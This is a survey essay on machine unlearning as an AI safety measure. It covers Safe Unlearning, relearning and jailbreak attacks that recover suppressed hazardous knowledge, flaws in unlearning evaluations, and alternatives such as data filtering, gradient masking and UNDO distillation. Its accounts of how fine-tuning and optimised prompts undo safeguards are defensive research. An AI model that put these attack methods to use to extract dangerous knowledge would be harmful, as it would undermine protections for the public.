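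Zhang's Tsinghua group offer a plausible reason. Jailbreaks disguise the question in many ways, but the harmful answers resemble one another in wording and in the model's internal representations. A model that has learned to avoid 100 of them therefore avoids many others. In an answer to an unseen question about hiring a killer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004. Even openings such as "Here are some steps" became very unlikely after harmful questions, while "Here" remained highly probable in an answer about business etiquette in Japan. This looks more like a change of behaviour than a loss of knowledge, although the paper's title suggests the latter.

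Safe Unlearning also trains on refusals written by GPT-4o, so the results don't support the idea that a developer needs only negative examples. They don't favour unlearning over preference training either. DPO did just as well when tuned to strongly suppress harmful answers, though it refused more harmless prompts. With a gentler setting, it let through 24.1% of hand-written jailbreaks on Llama, so how strongly training suppresses harmful answers seems to matter more than the choice of method.

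Safe Unlearning also worked less well when harmful answers could take many forms. There are a few ways to build a pipe bomb but countless ways to write a persuasive article denying a genocide, and PAIR's successes often involved open-ended requests like the second. Subtle bias and requests whose harmfulness depends on context were difficult for the same reason. The main experiments tested prompts, not fine-tuning. A later paper, *SafeLLM* (2025), used Safe Unlearning as a baseline on three other models and found that between 6.6% and 7.6% of jailbreaks succeeded, so the low rates aren't limited to the models originally tested.

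### Can the tests themselves be trusted?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that attacks meant to reveal hidden knowledge can also add knowledge. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors. When they fine-tuned it on questions about some of these authors, its accuracy also rose on questions about the others, although it had no information about them. The questions must contain patterns that give the answers away, so a recovery test on such data would make a model appear to have retained knowledge it never had.

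They also object to Łucki's optimised text, which is 100 tokens long. With a vocabulary of about 32,000, it can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Specifying the right option for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-way questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so in principle the text could contain the answers. This is only an upper limit, and Łucki's group optimised the text on just six questions, so it's hard to see how answers to the rest could have got in. But Feng and colleagues also showed that a similar text, optimised on a model that had memorised the test, raised an ordinary Llama model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary model had unlearned nothing, so a higher score after this kind of attack doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

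The answer format matters as well. With the optimised text, the model scored 53.9% on WMDP's biology questions when Feng's group took its most likely letter as the answer, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. The baselines differ, because a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right only when the model picks a letter. Still, someone planning an attack needs written instructions, which are much harder to produce than a correct letter, so evaluations can overstate recovery as well as miss it.

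Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule out re-teaching. They divided a set of unrelated facts in two, had Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) unlearn all of them, fine-tuned it on one part and tested it on the other. Since the facts were independent, learning that one event happened in 1912 should not help with the date of another. They then compared the result with the original model after the same fine-tuning:

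$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, as long as the method left the model's other abilities largely intact. The methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set. The last is close to Yao's method. The facts often came back even when the method didn't protect the model's other abilities. This is the strongest evidence that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, and Feng's objections do little to weaken it, because the original model received the same fine-tuning.

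Deeb and Roger found an exception when they first taught the model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then had it unlearn them. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers both kept the recovery rate below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same test, so little of what was unlearned can have remained. They suspect that fine-tuning leaves a shallow trace that is easy to erase, though they tried only one dataset of this kind. Models also learned the book in Yao's copyright test and the fictional authors in TOFU by fine-tuning, so success on either may be weak evidence that unlearning works on material from pretraining, the source of most harmful answers.

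### Why a little training undoes so much

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the problem to how a model's internal representations vary. These representations are long lists of numbers that, across many texts, vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. When Xiao's group applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting change was mostly along those few directions. Later fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them, but much less of the change along the others.

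Under a simplified, linear model of training, they derive how much of the change along direction *k* a relearning attack reverses after *T* steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. When an attack has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Unrelated text works as an attack because all text shares the dominant directions, so almost any training signal affects them.

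To make the change along the minor directions instead, Xiao's group remove the dominant directions from the representations before computing the unlearning loss, and combine this with an earlier technique by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang that removes them from the gradient. They tested both techniques with Deeb and Roger's split of the facts on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.0%. RMU lowered accuracy to 26.7%, and the attack raised it back to 49.8%. The best combination lowered it to 22.8%, and the attack raised it only to 26.4%, roughly the level of guessing. Its MMLU score stayed within a point of the original model's. On the cybersecurity questions, the attack raised the same combination's accuracy from 25.9% to 31.6%.

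Most of that gain came from Sondej and Yang's earlier technique. With the unlearning loss used in the best combination, accuracy returned to 58.8% when neither repair was added, 57.5% with only the new repair, 29.7% with only Sondej and Yang's, and 26.4% with both. This still fits the explanation, since both repairs avoid the dominant directions, but the new repair looks like a modest refinement. Xiao and colleagues did not test these models against jailbreaks.

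### What resistance costs

A method can also resist recovery by destroying more than it was meant to. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tried several jailbreaks on five unlearning methods and recorded the most successful one for each. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and SimNPO, a simplified NPO, looked equally effective before the attacks, scoring 25% and 26% on WMDP's biology questions. Under the strongest attack on each, SimNPO rose to 60% and RMU only to 28%.

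They then asked 100 harmless expert questions from neighbouring parts of biology, all of which the original model had answered correctly. The RMU model got 26% right, which is about chance. Its MMLU score had also fallen from 60% to 40%. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and no human expert checked the biology set, but a few bad questions can't explain a fall from 100% to chance. On this model, RMU resisted extraction partly because it had erased much of the related biology knowledge too.

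Most of the successful attacks needed access to the weights. Attacks that used only prompts and replies, as a member of the public using a chatbot would, mostly failed, although one raised a Zephyr model treated with another method from 27% to 54%. These failures are encouraging for the setting Yao had in mind, but a failed attack is weak evidence because the same attack can work better for one team than for another. Diamant and colleagues used Łucki's optimised-text attack on the same public RMU copy of Zephyr and recovered 36%, where Łucki's group had recovered 54%.

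Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for this kind of damage inside the model. They measured how much each of 12 unlearning methods changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its parameters on hazardous text, related harmless text and general text. Methods with similar forgetting scores had changed the model in very different ways, and some had barely changed it at all. RMU on Llama-3.1-8B was among the more precise methods, with almost no effect on general text, but it changed this sensitivity by 7.1% on hazardous text and by 6.0% on the related harmless text.

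## Where does unlearning sit in alignment practice now?

When Doshi and Stickland tested LLMU in 2024, they knew of no deployed system that used methods of this kind. There is little public sign that this has changed since. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes how AI companies currently limit access to dangerous capabilities by training models to refuse and running classifiers that screen prompts and answers. It mentions unlearning only as a technique that a little fine-tuning can reverse.

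Developers report removing dangerous material from their pretraining data. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, citing documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge in the model card for its open-weight model.

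A large company could still be using unlearning as a minor step without saying so. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, and they may be just as secretive about later training.

### From replacing RLHF to following it

Yao soon co-wrote a review with a different emphasis, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It opens by comparing the cost of unlearning with that of retraining a model from scratch, and it presents unlearning as a targeted treatment for models that can still give harmful answers after alignment. Its first example is Zephyr-7B, which had already gone through preference training.

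The review also adds two difficulties to those known from earlier work. Researchers rarely specify where forgetting should stop, although facts imply one another and harmless knowledge often overlaps with the knowledge they want to remove. They also seldom test whether an attacker could recover what a model has supposedly forgotten.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that unlearning cannot be a complete safety solution. One of their reasons, which applies directly to Yao's original aim, is that a model's values emerge from its knowledge and capabilities as a whole, so removing selected knowledge cannot reliably correct them. This is plausible for removing facts but less so for training directly against harmful answers, because the effect of that training carried over to unseen questions in the Tsinghua jailbreak experiments.

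Barez and colleagues' argument about dangerous knowledge is harder to answer. A model that has unlearned one way to make a toxic chemical may work out another from ordinary chemistry, and erasing the chemistry as well would hurt legitimate users. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because a developer can identify the specific data to remove.

*Position* (2026) explicitly treats capability control as a separate goal from alignment. RLHF teaches a model which of its abilities to use, whereas capability control tries to remove some of them. The paper defines a capability as controlled only if nobody can elicit it. A model that refuses a request until someone finds the right jailbreak may count as aligned in ordinary use, but the capability is not controlled.

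Official assessments now make the same distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls RLHF the main way to fine-tune models and lists unlearning separately, as a way to suppress abilities in high-risk domains. It adds that this suppression has so far been difficult to protect against harmful fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, calls careful filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release" and lists effective unlearning among the methods that still need research. Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers, also co-wrote the review with Yao, the paper by Barez's group and the main study of filtering, so these sources are not fully independent.

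### Filtering the training data

A few steps of fine-tuning cannot teach a model something it never learned in pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, then searched the training data for those terms. One version of the filter dropped every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining data. The other did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase used a small classifier to keep documents that only sounded dangerous.

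The filtered models did much worse on WMDP's biology questions, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as the best post-training defences O'Brien's group tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those defences but did not restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

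Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above chance. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work on a more capable model. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost accuracy.

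Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They either kept the model from learning from the flagged tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions, which weakens the objection that a model has to understand a danger to refuse questions about it.

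However, filtering would not have done the job Yao originally had in mind. Two earlier groups had removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. This is still a hypothesis, but it suggests that filtering is an alternative to unlearning mainly for removing knowledge.

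### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter depends on its labels. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier from O'Brien's study caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of those it flagged were hazardous. Their alternative, selective gradient masking, lets the model read everything and controls where it stores what it learns:

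1. Reserve a few parameters in every layer for the unwanted subject.
2. When the text is about that subject, update only the reserved parameters.
3. On some of the text known to be harmless, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. Train normally on everything else, including text with uncertain labels.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

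Mislabelled text does less damage this way because the reserved parameters, once they handle the subject, also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled examples. In a test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov's group left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The remaining parameters learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, while restoring it after RMU took 50. The model had only 254 million parameters, and the test measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could help with anything dangerous.

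Anthropic and AE Studio have since extended the idea to several subjects at once. With a separate module for each of four subjects, one training run yields 16 versions of a model, so a vetted laboratory could receive a version with virology knowledge while the public version lacks it. The method matched filtering the training data in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not applied it to any production model and says it may never do so.

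Gradient masking is much less useful once a model already has the knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving hazardous knowledge in a pretrained model into added "experts", subnetworks that developers can later remove. With masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after removing the experts, because masking controls where new learning goes but leaves existing knowledge in place. Moving more of that knowledge out required two further mechanisms.

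### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) begin by using it to show that a model's outputs are poor evidence that it has forgotten something. They trained a model that knew Korean to match the outputs of one that had never seen Korean. The student matched them almost perfectly, but it relearned Korean much faster than its teacher learned it. A student trained on the same outputs from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher.

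The difference must therefore come from what the old weights still contain, so a student model trained from scratch should be able to copy an unlearned model's behaviour without acquiring its hidden knowledge. Lee's group confirmed this with three unlearning methods, one of them similar to LLMU.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

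$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α ranges from 0, which leaves the unlearned model intact, to 1, which discards its weights. A higher α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. Lee's group calls the method UNDO. At its strongest setting, it was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data.

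That result comes from small models trained on languages and arithmetic. UNDO also slowed relearning on WMDP with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

### What durability costs

All three approaches give up some of the cheapness that was Yao's main point.

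| Method | Extra computing | Data to label | Use on an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | About one A100 hour per run on a 7–8 billion parameter model | A small forget set | Yes |
| Filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | Under 1% of pretraining | The whole corpus | Only by pretraining again |
| Selective gradient masking | 5–6% of pretraining | The whole corpus, with some errors tolerated | Only by pretraining again |
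| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80% of retraining from scratch | About 0.01% of the corpus | Yes |

The percentages for filtering and masking look small only because pretraining is so large. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter for a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. A common estimate of pretraining cost is six operations per parameter per token, which for their models gives

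$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

An A100 can perform at most about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Pretraining one of these models therefore took roughly 20,000 times as much computation as one of Doshi and Stickland's LLMU runs on a model of similar size.

The relevant figure depends on the developer. A leading company that is about to pretrain a model anyway pays only for the filter, so filtering is cheap. The developer Yao had in mind has few resources and uses someone else's model, so it would have to pay for the whole pretraining run, which it can't afford. A bad filter also takes longer to correct than a failed unlearning run, which wastes an hour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have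 to start again.

### Where cheap unlearning could still help

If users can reach a model only through an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning, unlearning only has to withstand prompts, and the company can also screen prompts and answers and block abusive users. How thorough the unlearning must be depends on what is being removed. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting. For copyrighted text, though, they consider stopping the model from reproducing the text to be enough under normal conditions. That was the goal of Yao's Harry Potter experiment, and it remains a reasonable use of his method, although a filter that compares answers with the protected text could also achieve it.

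His other applications have held up less well. Shankar and colleagues think unlearning is poorly suited to hallucination, because a false answer often doesn't come from any particular training example. Unlearning is also a weak basis for telling someone that their private data is gone, because it mostly hides information. For private data, Shankar and colleagues would require changes to the model's internal representations as well as its answers. Barez and colleagues are more hopeful about privacy, but they note that the law treats deletion as all or nothing, while existing tests can show only that it probably happened.

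Models with downloadable weights are a much harder case, because the developer can't monitor or recall them. Even filtering gives them only limited protection. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, and an attacker who can run it can probably run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues expect the attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training data, since the WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000. LLMU adds very little protection against such an attacker, because training on ordinary web text could undo it within about 100 steps.

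Post-training suppression can still cover a gap in filtering. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that redirects a model's internal activations on harmful text, largely prevented this. Fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage defeated every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking together. Using both therefore makes most sense for closed models, since someone who has only an interface cannot fine-tune.

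A cheap unlearning method may be most useful just before distillation. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost. However, the student has to start from random or heavily damaged weights, because a student already pretrained on unfiltered text will have learned the dangerous material.
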